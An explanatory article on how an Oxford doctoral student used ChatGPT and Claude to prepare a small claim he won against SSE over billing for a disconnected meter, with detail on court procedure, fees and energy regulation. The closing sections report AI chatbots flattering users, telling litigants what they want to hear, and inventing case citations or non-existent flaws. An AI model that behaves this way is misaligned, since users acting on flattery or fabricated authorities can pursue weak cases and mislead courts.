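# How an Oxford doctoral student used AI to win a small claim against SSE

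## The case in outline and how a small claim works

In July 2026 Lyle Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, won a case against the energy supplier SSE at the county court in Oxford. SSE had been demanding £1,091 from him for a disconnected electricity meter at his home. The judge declared that he did not owe the money and ordered SSE to pay him compensation. Hopkins had no legal training and argued the case himself, while SSE sent a barrister, a lawyer who specialises in presenting cases in court. He said he had prepared the whole claim using ChatGPT and Claude. Both run on large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents.

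A litigant in person is someone who conducts their own court case without a lawyer. Most of what is public about Hopkins's case comes from two press reports. Times Higher Education published *Oxford researcher fundraising to finish studies after bill fight* (2026) on 26 July, and Rose (2026) covered the case for the legal news site Legal Futures on 15 September, in *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*. Both rely heavily on what Hopkins told them. But Times Higher Education also saw the judgment, and Rose quotes from it, so the outcome is better supported than the account of how Hopkins achieved it.

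The dispute began in 2023, when Hopkins moved into a property with a working electricity supply and an old meter that was no longer connected. He started receiving bills for the old meter. Hopkins told Times Higher Education that he tried to change supplier, sought advice from SSE, and finally refused to pay. He also complained to the Energy Ombudsman, an independent body that decides complaints customers could not settle with their energy supplier. Rose reports that the ombudsman found in his favour but SSE still sent debt collectors after him. Hopkins began a court claim, which was heard on 20 July 2026. SSE has since apologised for any inconvenience but maintains that it followed the appropriate processes throughout.

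The win came in July, and the report that month was about a student whose research had suffered and who was raising money to finish it. It mentioned AI in half a sentence. Seven weeks later, in September, Rose put AI in the headline and reported that Hopkins had used it for every part of the preparation.

### From the first letter to the judgment

The Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, a chapter of the Civil Procedure Rules for civil courts in England and Wales, sets up the small claims track. This is a simplified county court procedure and the normal route for claims worth no more than £10,000. A few kinds of claim have lower limits. For example, a tenant who wants the landlord to carry out repairs can use the track only if the work would cost £1,000 or less. Claims for a remedy for harassment relating to residential premises cannot use the track, whatever their value.

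The process starts with a letter before action, which tells the other side that a claim will follow unless they settle the dispute. If they don't settle, the claimant fills in a claim form, either online or on paper, and pays a fee. The government's guide, *Make a court claim for money*, tells some people to use the paper form, including anyone who does not yet know the exact amount of their claim. The claimant can add interest, usually at 8% a year, which on £1,000 comes to £80 a year or about 22p a day.

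The court then sends the claim to the defendant, who has to respond by a set date. If the defendant doesn't respond, the claimant can get a default judgment. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports official figures showing that 94% of the 368,000 judgments the county court issued from April to June 2026 were default judgments. Cases that end with two sides arguing in front of a judge, as Hopkins's did, are unusual.

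A defendant who wants to fight the claim answers it by filing a defence. In it, the defendant can admit a fact, deny it, or put the claimant to proof, which means neither admitting nor denying the fact but requiring the claimant to prove it. The defendant can do this in one sentence, and the claimant may then have to spend an evening searching old emails for evidence. The court sends the claimant a copy of the defence and, according to the European e-Justice Portal, also sends litigants in person form N180 to complete before the case continues.

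The next step is mediation, which is compulsory when a defendant disputes a claim of £10,000 or less. It is free and takes place by telephone, in an appointment of up to an hour. A court mediator speaks to each side separately and tries to find terms both will accept. Any agreement they reach is binding. If they cannot agree, neither side may tell the judge what happened in the appointment. A judge can throw out the case of a party who misses the appointment, or make that party pay all the court costs even if they win.

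If mediation doesn't settle the dispute, the court allocates the claim to the small claims track and gives directions, which are instructions on how to prepare. The standard direction requires each side, at least 14 days before the hearing, to file with the court and send to the other side copies of every document it intends to rely on. The court must give at least 21 days' notice of the hearing date unless the parties agree to less.

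The general rules on disclosure, which in larger cases can force a party to reveal documents that damage its own side, do not apply on the small claims track. The court can still order a party to provide further information, but a customer in dispute with a company cannot count on seeing the company's internal records. The customer has to build the case mostly from their own bills, letters and emails, which someone has to put in order.

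The bundle does that job. It is the file of documents that the judge and both sides use at the hearing, with numbered pages so that everyone can find the same email at the same moment. A party may add a skeleton argument, a short written outline of its legal case that cites the authorities (statutes and earlier court decisions) it relies on. Part 27 requires copies of documents and does not mention skeleton arguments, but Hopkins produced one along with his bundle.

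The hearing is meant to be manageable for people without lawyers. Under rule 27.8 it is informal, and the judge may run it in any way that seems fair. The strict rules of evidence do not apply, so a judge can look at a document or hear a second-hand account without the formalities of a bigger trial. Witnesses do not have to swear an oath. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's consultation paper *Part 27* (2026) reprints a practice direction that supplements the rules. Under it, the judge may question every witness before anyone else does, and may limit cross-examination, the questioning of a witness by the opposing side, to a fixed time or a particular issue. A judge who uses these powers does some of the work that a barrister would do for a side that has none.

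The same practice direction lets parties present their own case or send a lawyer or a lay representative. A company can send any of its officers or employees, so SSE did not have to bring a barrister.

The court can currently decide a small claim without a hearing only if all the parties agree. In its May 2026 consultation, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee proposed dropping that condition. A judge could then direct that a claim be decided on the parties' written documents alone. A party could file brief objections, which the judge would have to consider.

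After the hearing the judge gives a decision and reasons, which can be brief, normally aloud on the same day. Rule 27.3 lets the judge grant any final remedy available on the tracks for larger cases. These remedies include a declaration, a binding statement of the parties' legal position, which is how a small claims judge could rule that Hopkins owed SSE nothing for the meter. A party who thinks the judge made a mistake has 21 days to appeal. If the loser does not pay, the winner has to go back to the court and pay another fee for enforcement, such as having bailiffs collect the money.

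Legal Futures reports that small claims reaching trial between April and June 2026 had taken a median of 41 weeks from the start of the claim, and a mean of 48.5 weeks.

### What a claim costs, and why a lawyer rarely pays

The claimant pays the court one fee to start the claim and another for the hearing. *Civil court fees (EX50)*, the official list, gives both fees, which depend on the value of the claim.

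| Value of claim | Fee to start | Hearing fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £300 | £35 | £27 | £62 |
| £300.01 to £500 | £50 | £59 | £109 |
| £500.01 to £1,000 | £70 | £85 | £155 |
| £1,000.01 to £1,500 | £80 | £123 | £203 |
| £1,500.01 to £3,000 | £115 | £181 | £296 |
| £3,000.01 to £5,000 | £205 | £346 | £551 |
| £5,000.01 to £10,000 | £455 | £346 | £801 |

The list dates from July 2025, but these figures still hold. The Ministry of Justice raised many other fees on 13 July 2026, a week before Hopkins's hearing, but it did not change the fees for starting money claims or for trials, according to Gold (2026) in *Civil way*. The fee for asking a county court for something other than money, such as an injunction, rose from £377 to £387, according to *Court and tribunal fees*. A claimant who wants both an order of this kind and damages has to pay both fees. People on low incomes can apply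 for help with fees. Anyone who misses the deadline for the hearing fee without applying for help loses the claim automatically.

A claimant who wins can get the court fees back from the other side. Lawyers' fees are another matter. In most civil litigation in England and Wales the loser can expect to pay much of the winner's legal bill, but rule 27.14 rules that out on the small claims track, with a short list of exceptions. Besides court fees, the judge can order the loser to pay:

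- a fixed sum for issuing the claim;
- reasonable travel and overnight expenses for attending the hearing;
- up to £95 a day for each party or witness who loses earnings or leave by attending;
- up to £750 for each expert, if the court allowed one;
- up to £260 for legal advice, but only where the claim included an injunction or an order to perform a contract.

The one open-ended exception is for a party who has behaved unreasonably. Refusing a settlement offer does not in itself count as unreasonable, though the judge may take it into account. This was relevant to Hopkins because Rose reports that he refused an offer from SSE larger than the sum he eventually won. On the other tracks, a claimant who refuses a formal offer and then fails to beat it in court can end up paying the other side's costs from the date the period for accepting the offer ended, normally at least 21 days after it was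 made.

Under this rule, if Hopkins had lost, SSE could not have made him pay for its barrister unless he had behaved unreasonably. The rule also means that anyone who hires a lawyer for a small claim pays for that lawyer, win or lose.

The official *Solicitors' guideline hourly rates* for 2026 are benchmarks that judges use to assess legal costs, and individual firms may charge more or less. For Oxford, the rates are £295 an hour for a solicitor with more than eight years' experience, £247 for one with more than four, £201 for a more junior solicitor and £142 for a trainee or paralegal. In a dispute over £1,000, the whole sum would buy just under five hours of work at £201 an hour, or less than three and a half at £295.

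Five hours is not much time for a contested case. If the junior solicitor needs ten, a modest estimate for the letter, the claim form, the evidence and the hearing, the bill is £2,010. A client who wins everything receives £1,000 and gets the £155 in court fees back, but is still £1,010 worse off than before the claim. A client who loses is £2,165 worse off. Even if a trainee did all ten hours, for £1,420, a client who won everything would be £420 worse off.

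A litigant in person, by contrast, stands to gain £1,000 and risks £155, plus perhaps some of the other side's travel expenses and lost earnings. Ignoring those extras, the claim is worth bringing for the money alone if its chance of success is above about 13% (155 divided by 1,155). Hopkins told Rose that he could not afford a lawyer at the time, but on these figures hiring one for a claim of this size would have been unwise anyway.

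The 13% excludes the claimant's own time, which the rules barely compensate. The £95 a day covers only attendance at the hearing. Hopkins told Times Higher Education that contesting the debt had taken "at the very least a hundred hours", and elsewhere in the same report he speaks of hundreds. Some of that time goes on the facts of the dispute, but a newcomer also has to learn the procedure. Drawing on a report for the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, Prince writes in *How digital reform could rescue the county courts* that most people who want to bring a small claim are perplexed by how justice itself works.

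## How a disconnected meter led to a £1,091 demand

Hopkins told Times Higher Education that the disconnected meter came from an "old, failed conversion". He may have meant an attempt to split the building into flats, or to turn business premises into a home. The second would help explain the prices SSE charged, but neither press report specifies which he meant.

In a passage of the judgment that Rose quotes, the judge said SSE was billing a single home for two accounts, at commercial rates, and knew that its customer was a householder. Hopkins estimated that the bills were about three times what they should have been. Neither report breaks down the £1,091, so it is hard to check his estimate or tell how much of the excess came from the commercial rates and how much from the second account.

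A disconnected meter records no electricity, so charges for it can only be estimates of use, fees such as late payment charges, or standing charges, the fixed daily amount a customer pays for having a supply. Standing charges alone could have produced a debt of this size. At an illustrative rate of £1.50 a day, they would come to £1,095 in two years.

### Which SSE company sent the bills

SSE Group sold its household supply business to OVO Energy in January 2020, according to SSE Energy Solutions' website. The SSE name stayed on household bills for a while. OVO had the right to use it for a "transitional period", Which? reported in *Ovo buys SSE energy broadband and home services customers* (2020). SSE Group kept the arm that supplies businesses, charities and public bodies, which trades as SSE Energy Solutions. Its *Legal information* gives the company behind that name as SSE Energy Supply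 Limited.

SSE Group had stopped supplying households about three years before Hopkins moved in. Times Higher Education calls the company he sued SSE Energy and Rose calls it SSE, but neither gives its full legal name. It was probably SSE's business supplier, because the judge mentioned commercial rates and SSE's own spokesperson commented on the case and promised payment, which would be odd if the debt had belonged to OVO. If so, Hopkins was a householder with an account at a company that sells to organisations, and it may have had no household tariff to move him to.

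### How an occupier can owe money without signing anything

The details of Hopkins's account are not public, but the way the British electricity market keeps its records makes this kind of dispute possible. Each point where a property takes electricity from the network has a reference number, which industry records link to one supplier at a time. A home with two meters can therefore have two numbers and two accounts, and both numbers stay with their suppliers when the occupier moves out. If an old meter goes out of use and nobody closes its number, the supplier still has an open account, which can end up in the next occupier's name.

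The legal basis for such a bill is a deemed contract, which the law treats as existing although nobody agreed to it. When a supplier provides electricity to premises without a contract, the Electricity Act 1989 treats the occupier as having made one, or the owner if the premises are empty. The supplier can then sue for unpaid bills as it would under any other contract, according to *Gas and electricity deemed contracts*, an article from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row. The rule is practical because people who move house usually use electricity before they have thought about a supplier, and someone has to pay for it.

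This is hard to apply to a disconnected meter, because no electricity passes through it. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, said in 2010 that in its "general and non-binding view" a deemed contract arises only if someone consumes energy. It added that interpreting the legislation was a matter for the courts.

In June 2026, Ofgem's *Changes to Guidance on Deemed Contracts* (2026) proposed a different test, based on whether the customer was able to consume energy. Under the draft, someone who moved into a property with a connected meter could owe standing charges without using any electricity. But if the meter was disconnected or there was no meter, a deemed contract "would likely not exist". That is very close to Hopkins's situation. The consultation closed on 16 July, four days before Hopkins's hearing, and on 17 November Ofgem announced in *Consultation on Deemed Contracts and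 Standard Licence Conditions 7.3 and 7.4* (2026) that it would not adopt the test.

Dropping the test does not make people liable for disconnected meters, because nobody can consume electricity through one. The 2010 view therefore leads to the same answer as the abandoned draft. A supplier's best reply would probably be a factual one, for example that the meter was still live for some of the period or that nobody had asked for a disconnection until late on. Even the draft said that a deemed contract might still arise where a disconnection request had been delayed.

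Hopkins did use electricity at the property through the working meter, and the supplier could charge him for it even without a signed contract. He disputed the other account, which was for the disconnected meter.

### Household or business

Under the supply licence, a property is domestic if its electricity is used wholly or mainly for domestic purposes, even if it is billed as a business. But suppliers work from records that can be out of date, so a meter installed for a shop may keep its business classification long after the shop has become a flat.

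Ofgem's *Updated debt and disconnection guidance* (2026) covers households living in premises that a supplier has classed as non-domestic. Ofgem expects suppliers to have ways of spotting these households during sales, metering appointments and site visits, and to pause any move to cut off the supply when they find one.

A householder billed as a business loses the protection of Ofgem's price cap, which limits what a supplier can charge a household on a deemed contract, and gets a looser test instead. For businesses, the licence only requires a supplier to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the terms are not "unduly onerous". Terms fail that test if, for example, they earn the supplier significantly more than the supply costs, by a margin significantly wider than it makes on its business customers generally. Ofgem interprets this as allowing a deemed rate above an ordinary contract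 rate if the supplier can justify the difference, for example by the risk that customers it has never spoken to will not pay.

It also affects switching. A deemed contract cannot tie a customer to a fixed term or charge an exit fee, but a supplier may block a switch because of unpaid debt if the customer is a household, though not if it is a business on a deemed contract. Hopkins said he had tried to change supplier. SSE could have objected because of the debt only if it was treating him as a householder, in which case the cap applied to his rates. The press reports do not explain why the switch failed, and there may have been another obstacle.

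### The 12-month limit on old charges

According to Ofgem's *Energy Back-billing project*, a condition in the supply licence stops suppliers from charging households and microbusinesses for energy used more than 12 months before the date of the bill. The limit also applies to standing charges, according to the Energy Ombudsman's *What is back billing?* page. A supplier that sends its first bill in June 2026 for a supply that began in January 2024 can charge only from June 2025 onwards.

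The limit does not apply to amounts the supplier has already billed. When Ofgem announced the ban, it explained that the limit also does not protect customers who prevent accurate readings, for instance by tampering with the meter. Suppliers sometimes break the rules, and Which?'s *Energy bills* reports that Ofgem has warned them of fines.

The limit was probably of little use to Hopkins. He said the bills kept coming and the debt "just kept racking up", which suggests that SSE was billing him as the charges accrued. The rule also only reduces an old debt, whereas Hopkins argued that he had never owed the money.

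### What the Energy Ombudsman can do

A customer has to complain to the supplier first. The supplier then has up to eight weeks to sort the problem out, according to Energy Ombudsman's *Our process*. The customer can go to the ombudsman sooner if the supplier states in a deadlock letter that it cannot do anything more. The ombudsman's service is free.

After opening a case, the customer has up to 14 days to send evidence. The supplier can send its own, or admit fault and try to settle before any investigation begins. The ombudsman then decides the dispute on the information submitted, taking into account the law, regulation and good industry practice. This takes six weeks on average. A customer who later goes to court will need much the same bills and emails there.

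The Energy Ombudsman can order a supplier to apologise, pay up to £10,000 (£20,000 to a small business), and take practical steps such as crediting or cancelling an account or changing a tariff, according to its *We may be able to help resolve your energy dispute*. The average award is around £50, so for someone in Hopkins's position, having the account cancelled is worth far more than the typical payment. The ombudsman cannot fine a supplier or dictate how it operates.

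The ombudsman's decisions bind only the supplier, and only if the customer accepts them. A customer can decline a decision and go to court instead. If the customer accepts, the supplier is legally required to carry out the remedy within 28 days. If the supplier misses that deadline, the ombudsman asks why and keeps the customer informed until the remedy is complete.

Suppliers carry out most remedies on time. In 2025, 11% were late or still outstanding, according to the UK government's *Fairer, faster redress in the energy market* (2026). The ombudsman had agreed an extension in just under half of those cases, so about 6% of all remedies were late without permission. Suppliers told the government that some decisions were poor or impossible to implement. The government asked for more evidence and concluded that unworkable decisions did not explain the failures.

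It now plans to let the ombudsman order compensation when a supplier acts late or not at all, and to clarify the legal standing of the ombudsman's decisions. Both changes need legislation. It also plans changes that don't, including cutting the supplier's eight weeks to six and the target for the ombudsman's decision from six weeks to four. Together these cuts would shorten the longest normal wait from 14 weeks to 10. On 17 July 2026, three days before Hopkins's hearing, the Energy Ombudsman (2026) still described the eight-week rule as current.

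Suppliers have a financial reason to settle early. They estimate that each ombudsman dispute costs them around £750, compared with a debt of £1,091 in this case. Customers often give up. The government cites a Which? estimate that about 1.2 million energy customers gave up trying to resolve a problem in 2024 and lost a total of £166 million, or roughly £138 each. Hopkins was unusual in reaching the ombudsman, and even more so in going to court.

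### The debt collectors and SSE's response

Only Rose reports that the ombudsman had found in Hopkins's favour before SSE sent the debt collectors. In Times Higher Education, Hopkins says only that SSE kept seeking the money after he reported the matter to the ombudsman. Neither report states when the ombudsman made the decision, what the remedy was, or whether Hopkins accepted the decision.

The ombudsman's decision bound SSE only if he accepted it. He may have turned it down because he wanted more than the ombudsman had offered, and a customer who does that is free to sue. SSE would then have been chasing a debt that an independent body had just rejected, which is poor customer service but not a breach of a binding decision. Or he may have accepted the decision and gone to court because the demands continued, in which case SSE would have been ignoring a decision that bound it.

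Suppliers often pass unpaid bills to outside agencies, which keep sending letters if the supplier cancels a debt without recalling it. If the supplier cancelled the balance without correcting the meter's record, the account would also start accruing charges again the next day. Nothing published shows whether either of these happened to Hopkins.

A debt collector does not have a bailiff's powers, and without a court judgment against Hopkins, nobody could lawfully have taken his belongings to pay this bill. But the letters still affected Hopkins, who told Times Higher Education that he was trying to do demanding research while worrying about "debt collectors turning up". Rose's account of the judgment suggests that the judge also took the collection seriously, and Times Higher Education quotes the court's warning that continuing it would amount to harassment.

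After the judgment, SSE apologised and defended its conduct in a statement to Times Higher Education. A spokesperson said SSE had followed "appropriate processes", which included complying with industry procedures and "fully implementing the outcome of the associated civil matter". The spokesperson also said SSE would pay the compensation.

The statement leaves out the ombudsman, the second account and the debt collectors. If the "civil matter" was the court case, it is also odd to say SSE had fully implemented the outcome when the compensation was still unpaid. SSE may well have followed its usual steps for an unpaid business account, but the judge objected that SSE knew it was dealing with someone's home.

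## What the AI tools did in preparing the claim

Hopkins told Rose that he used AI to prepare the entire claim: a paginated bundle of over 100 pages, a skeleton argument with authorities, a second bundle answering evidence SSE had served late, and a plan for cross-examination. He sounded more cautious in Times Higher Education, where he said that AI had helped him build the bundles and the case but that the work had still taken much of his time and energy.

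The cautious version is easier to believe, because each of these documents needs facts and decisions that a chatbot cannot supply. The documents and his prompts are not public, so readers have to infer how he worked from his remarks to the press and what the tools could do at the time.

### Which tool he used at each stage

Hopkins started with an old version of ChatGPT, which he said hallucinated a lot more than later versions and was poor at checking actual laws and cases. Rose does not give the version number. If the claim took the median 41 weeks to reach a hearing on 20 July 2026, Hopkins started it in early October 2025, more than six months before the next model he mentions came out. He therefore probably had only the weakest of his tools when he decided what to claim for, and he told Rose he would claim differently now.

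Hopkins used ChatGPT 5.5 to collect the evidence. OpenAI released this model to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April 2026 and lists online research, data analysis and document-heavy work among its strengths (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that a version called GPT-5.5 Instant can also search a user's past chats, uploaded files and Gmail, which would suit a dispute conducted by email. Hopkins may have used that feature or uploaded the files himself.

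Hopkins used Claude Fable for legal work late in the case and called it "great". He said it found case law while he was preparing the court documents about three weeks before the hearing. His account only just fits the dates when Fable was available. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that it returned on 1 July, 19 days before Hopkins's hearing.

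If the court gave the standard direction on documents, Hopkins had until about 6 July to finish his main bundle. He would have had less than a week to use Fable after the suspension, plus any work he had done with it in the three days before.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 as its most capable generally available model and claimed particular gains on long tasks and reasoning from documents. Its evidence for the gains in document reasoning came from a finance test, which is only indirect evidence of how well the model does legal work.

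Both of the later models could process Hopkins's whole file at once. A model's context window is the amount of text it can work with at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a 100-page bundle comes to about 40,000 tokens. That is about 4% of the million-token window that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists and that OpenAI offers developers with GPT-5.5.

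A model given the whole file can still pick out the wrong page. OpenAI reports a test that hides eight very similar passages in a long text and asks the model for one of them. GPT-5.5 scored 90.0% on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the range that a 100-page bundle falls into. A customer's correspondence poses much the same problem, since emails from a complaints department look a lot alike. A tool that scores 90% is very useful for finding a page, but the user still has to open the page before citing it.

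### The bundle

In a billing dispute, the bundle normally holds the claim form and defence, the bills, the complaint emails and replies, any ombudsman decision, and letters from debt collectors. Photographs of the meter would be useful in a case like this. An index goes at the front.

Much of the work is clerical. A model can take a folder of exported emails and scanned letters, extract the date, sender and subject from each, remove duplicates from long email threads, sort the rest and draft the index. It can also write a short program that joins the files and numbers the pages. Hopkins, who works part-time as a software engineer, would have had no trouble running such a program. The same process produces a chronology, a dated list of who told whom what, which the other three documents draw on.

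The person has to find the documents, because a model has no access to a letter in a drawer or a phone call that nobody wrote down. The person also has to choose what to include. Leaving out an awkward email is risky, because the other side probably has a copy and can produce it.

It is easy to make small errors without noticing. A model may read 03/04/2025 as 4 March when a British company meant 3 April, and so place a reply before the letter it answers. If someone adds a document at page 20 after the skeleton argument is finished, every reference to a later page in the skeleton is wrong. The judge also needs to see the emails themselves, not a model's summaries of them.

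Using AI tools also raises a privacy concern, because a bundle like this one contains a home address and account numbers. The Global Legal Post's *AI-powered litigants in person* warns that people may put sensitive material into public AI tools without understanding the consequences.

A claimant with good documents can still lose by breaking the rules on handling them. *AI in the dock* (Laight and Laver, 2026) describes a county court claim brought by a litigant in person who had relied extensively on an AI legal tool called Grapple Law. The court struck out the claim, ending the case without a trial, because the claimant had not complied with the Civil Procedure Rules. The claim was against an employer, and the other side suspected fraud, so the case was very different from a dispute over an electricity bill. But a person who brings a small claim must also meet deadlines and follow the court's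 directions, even if a chatbot has told them something different.

Hopkins's bundle seems to have been effective. Rose reports that the judge noted Hopkins had produced the necessary documents wherever SSE had required him to prove a point.

### The letter SSE said it had not received

Hopkins told Rose that he corrected multiple errors in SSE's defence. In one, SSE said it had not received his letter before action, although its own emails showed that it had received and answered the letter.

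An invented file, with made-up dates, page numbers and wording, shows how checking against the correspondence exposes this kind of error.

| Bundle page | Date | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3 September | Hopkins emails SSE a letter before action, giving it 14 days to cancel the debt |
| 32 | 3 September | SSE's system sends an automatic acknowledgement |
| 35 | 16 September | An SSE employee replies to "your letter of 3 September" and refuses to cancel the debt |
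| 12 | 10 November | SSE files its defence, stating in paragraph 9 that it received no letter before action |

The user first asks the model to split the defence into single factual statements, each with its paragraph number, because one paragraph can contain several statements of which only one is wrong. The user then asks which documents in the chronology support or contradict each statement, with the page number and exact words. For paragraph 9, the model should return pages 32 and 35.

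The user then opens both pages. Page 32 proves only that the email arrived at SSE's address. Page 35 is much stronger evidence because it is a reply, and nobody can answer a letter they have not received. The reply is still worth checking, to confirm that it came from SSE rather than a debt collector and that it answers this letter rather than an earlier complaint. SSE was billing Hopkins's home on two accounts, so an email about the working meter could easily end up in the wrong place.

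A patient person could do all this by hand, but the model treats every sentence the same way. Someone reading a defence for the first time is likely to go straight to the part about the debt and skip a routine line about correspondence.

The main danger is that a model asked to find contradictions will probably produce some, and they may not all be real. For example, SSE might say it has no record of a phone call that Hopkins remembers making. Both accounts can be true, and a claimant who accuses the company of lying will look careless.

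Courts expect claimants to give a warning before they sue, so SSE's statement about the missing letter might have counted against Hopkins if he had not corrected it, even though the letter did not decide whether he owed £1,091. Correcting the statement may also have made the judge less willing to take the rest of SSE's defence on trust.

### The skeleton argument

A good skeleton argument cites an authority for every point of law and a page of the bundle for every fact. Neither press report names the authorities Hopkins cited. One obvious candidate is the Electricity Act 1989, which creates deemed contracts.

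A model can suggest arguments, search for authorities and write a clear draft in minutes. Legal research is the least safe of these uses. In June 2025 the High Court said in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* that free tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". Fable 5 came out a year later, and Hopkins's experience with early and late tools suggests that they changed a lot in between, though he still tells people to check everything.

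An invented case can look real. ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* describes a taxpayer in a dispute with HMRC, the UK tax authority, over pandemic support for the self-employed. His skeleton argument cited Ali v HMRC and Kamran v HMRC, each with a year, a reference number and a plausible summary of the tribunal's decision. HMRC searched for the cases and found that they did not exist. The taxpayer filed a new version without them and accepted at the hearing that he had used AI.

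To catch this, the user has to look up the reference number and read the judgment, because searching for the parties' names is not enough. In another case, reported by the law firm CMS, a skeleton argument cited a Court of Appeal decision called Chapman v Tameside Hospital NHS Foundation Trust. The real case between those parties was in the county court. Someone who searched for the names might have found a trace of that case and stopped there.

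Errors can be harder to spot when a draft cites a real statute or case but overstates what it supports. For example, Ofgem's 2010 statement on deemed contracts would have been useful to Hopkins, but it was not binding. A draft stating that "Ofgem has ruled" on the question would be wrong, and searching for the document would not reveal the mistake, because the document is real. The law firm Browne Jacobson considers AI output that "looks professionally written while being quietly wrong" the most dangerous kind in litigation.

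Fable 5's training data ends in January 2026, so it does not include Ofgem's draft guidance on disconnected meters, published in June 2026. The model would have to search the web to find the draft, and the user would then have to tell the judge that it was only a proposal.

This part of the work is getting easier. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 82.1% on a test of multi-step searching, up from 68.7% for Fable 5.1.

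The user also has to keep the document short. Lee's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* describes a 300-page skeleton argument produced with ChatGPT. Fable 5 could produce one that long in a single reply, since its limit is 128,000 tokens, or about 320 pages at 400 tokens a page. A judge with a few hours for a small claim will not read that much, and the good points will be lost among the bad ones.

### Answering SSE's late evidence

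SSE served some of its evidence late, and Hopkins told Rose that he answered it with a supplemental bundle within a day. If SSE had the same deadline of about 6 July, the late documents probably arrived in the two weeks before the hearing.

A supplemental bundle contains the documents that answer the new evidence, usually with a short covering note, and continues the main bundle's page numbering. The hard part is working out what needs an answer. If the other side sends a log of 40 entries from a customer's account, for example, a model that already has the chronology can compare the two and may find that 35 entries repeat what the main bundle covers. The claimant then has five to deal with, and the model can search the remaining correspondence for anything relevant to them and draft the note.

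The tools probably saved Hopkins the most time here, when he was under the most pressure. He could sort his own emails on a free weekend, but he had only days to review evidence that arrived just before the hearing.

The claimant first has to decide whether to answer the late evidence. They could instead ask the judge to ignore it because it came late, or ask for more time, which could mean a new hearing date and another long wait. Answering quickly avoids that delay, but the judge may be reluctant to look at a reply that also arrives after the deadline. A claimant can also object to the late evidence and have an answer ready in case the judge lets it in.

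A skeleton argument written over a week can be checked several times, but a note written overnight may be checked only once, by someone tired. In a law firm, a colleague would look it over. A litigant in person could ask a friend to check each date in the note against the page it refers to, which takes no legal knowledge.

The software was cheap. After 7 July, Claude subscribers had to buy extra credits to use Fable. At Anthropic's developer price of $10 per million input tokens, having a model read the whole 100-page bundle would have cost about 40 cents.

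### The cross-examination plan

A cross-examination plan lists the facts that a witness for the other side ought to accept, the page that proves each one, and the questions in order. The model can produce a first version from the contradictions it found in the defence. In the invented file above, the questions about the letter might be:

1. In paragraph 9 of the defence, SSE states that it received no letter before action. Is that still its position?
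2. Could you turn to page 35? Is that an email from SSE?
3. What is the date on it?
4. Would you read out the first line?
5. So SSE had received Mr Hopkins's letter by 16 September?

Each question covers one fact, and from the second question onwards the answer is on the page in front of the witness. The plan should stop after the fifth question. A sixth, about why SSE told the court otherwise, would give the witness a chance to explain that the person who drafted the defence could not see that mailbox. The judge can see why page 35 matters without it.

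A model can also play the witness in a rehearsal, which is useful for someone who has never questioned anyone in court. It may concede points more easily than a real employee would, so the user can ask for evasive answers and then practise bringing it back to the document.

Some or all of the plan may be useless at the hearing, because the judge has already asked the same questions or cuts the cross-examination short, or because the other side brings no witness. SSE's barrister was there to argue the case, not to give evidence, so Hopkins could not have cross-examined the barrister. Without a witness, the same material becomes a short statement to the judge that paragraph 9 is wrong and that page 35 proves it.

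The claimant also has to understand the case well enough to talk about it. The Law Society Gazette reported on an employment tribunal claimant who had used ChatGPT to write her witness statement and submissions. The judge found these documents wordy but relevant, and her spoken arguments vague. He had a strong feeling that she did not understand her own claim.

Hopkins used general-purpose chatbots and had to argue his case himself, which people who pay for a specialist service can avoid. Garfield AI, a regulated law firm built around AI, prepared the documents for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelancer who sued for £7,000 in unpaid fees. According to Computer Weekly, the firm then hired a junior barrister, Li, for the three-hour trial, and Camal Taquidir won. She paid Garfield around £400. Legal Cheek reported that Li called the AI-drafted documents "more than sufficient for the purposes of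 this trial".

### His advice to other consumers

Hopkins told Rose that consumers should use AI in their claims but must check all the references and cases it quotes. He also warned that current AI systems tend to tell people what they want to hear, which he called dangerous.

The first piece of advice is tedious to follow but not difficult. Judgments of the higher courts are free on the National Archives website, and statutes are free on legislation.gov.uk. For each authority, the user needs to find the original, read the passage the model relied on and confirm that it supports the point. If the user cannot find the original, they should remove the reference.

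Professionals also sometimes fail to check citations. In June 2026 the Law Society Gazette reported on Cork & Anor v Smith, in which a junior lawyer at the large firm Pinsent Masons had used AI to produce misleading documents. The lawyers responsible for the case did not know about the AI use. Checking the original citations would have kept the errors from reaching the court.

Sycophancy, which Hopkins warned about, is harder to guard against because no website can confirm that an argument is weak. Lawyers Weekly's *Hallucinated scepticism* attributes it partly to training that adjusts models towards answers users approve of. The Global Legal Post points out that an encouraging model can make a litigant more confident in a poor case and less willing to settle. Unlike many claimants, Hopkins had at least one opinion on the merits that did not come from a chatbot, because an ombudsman had decided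 in his favour.

Lawyers Weekly argues that the obvious remedy, asking the model to criticise the case, can also fail. Training also rewards a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty, so a model that finds no real flaw may make one up. The user then spends time fixing a nonexistent problem and may still miss the real one.

A better method is to give the model the claim and the defence without saying which side the user is on, and ask for the strongest case for each party, with a page number for every fact. The user can then check the criticism against those pages. This requires a new chat with the memory features turned off, because a tool that can search past conversations may find months of complaints about SSE, which would reveal the user's side.

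## What the court decided, awarded and refused

Hopkins argued his case against SSE's barrister on 20 July. Rose names the judge as District Judge Walker, while Times Higher Education reports that a deputy district judge decided the case. The discrepancy does not affect the result, because deputies are part-time judges who can make the same orders in a small claim as full-time district judges.

Hopkins won on everything except one claim for £250.

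| Issue | What the judge did |
|---|---|
| SSE's demand for £1,091 | Declared that Hopkins did not owe it |
| Distress and inconvenience | Awarded £750 |
| Effect on his credit score | Dismissed the claim for £250 |
| Further debt collection | Added a recital that it would amount to harassment |
| Interest and costs | Added £337.88 for the two together |

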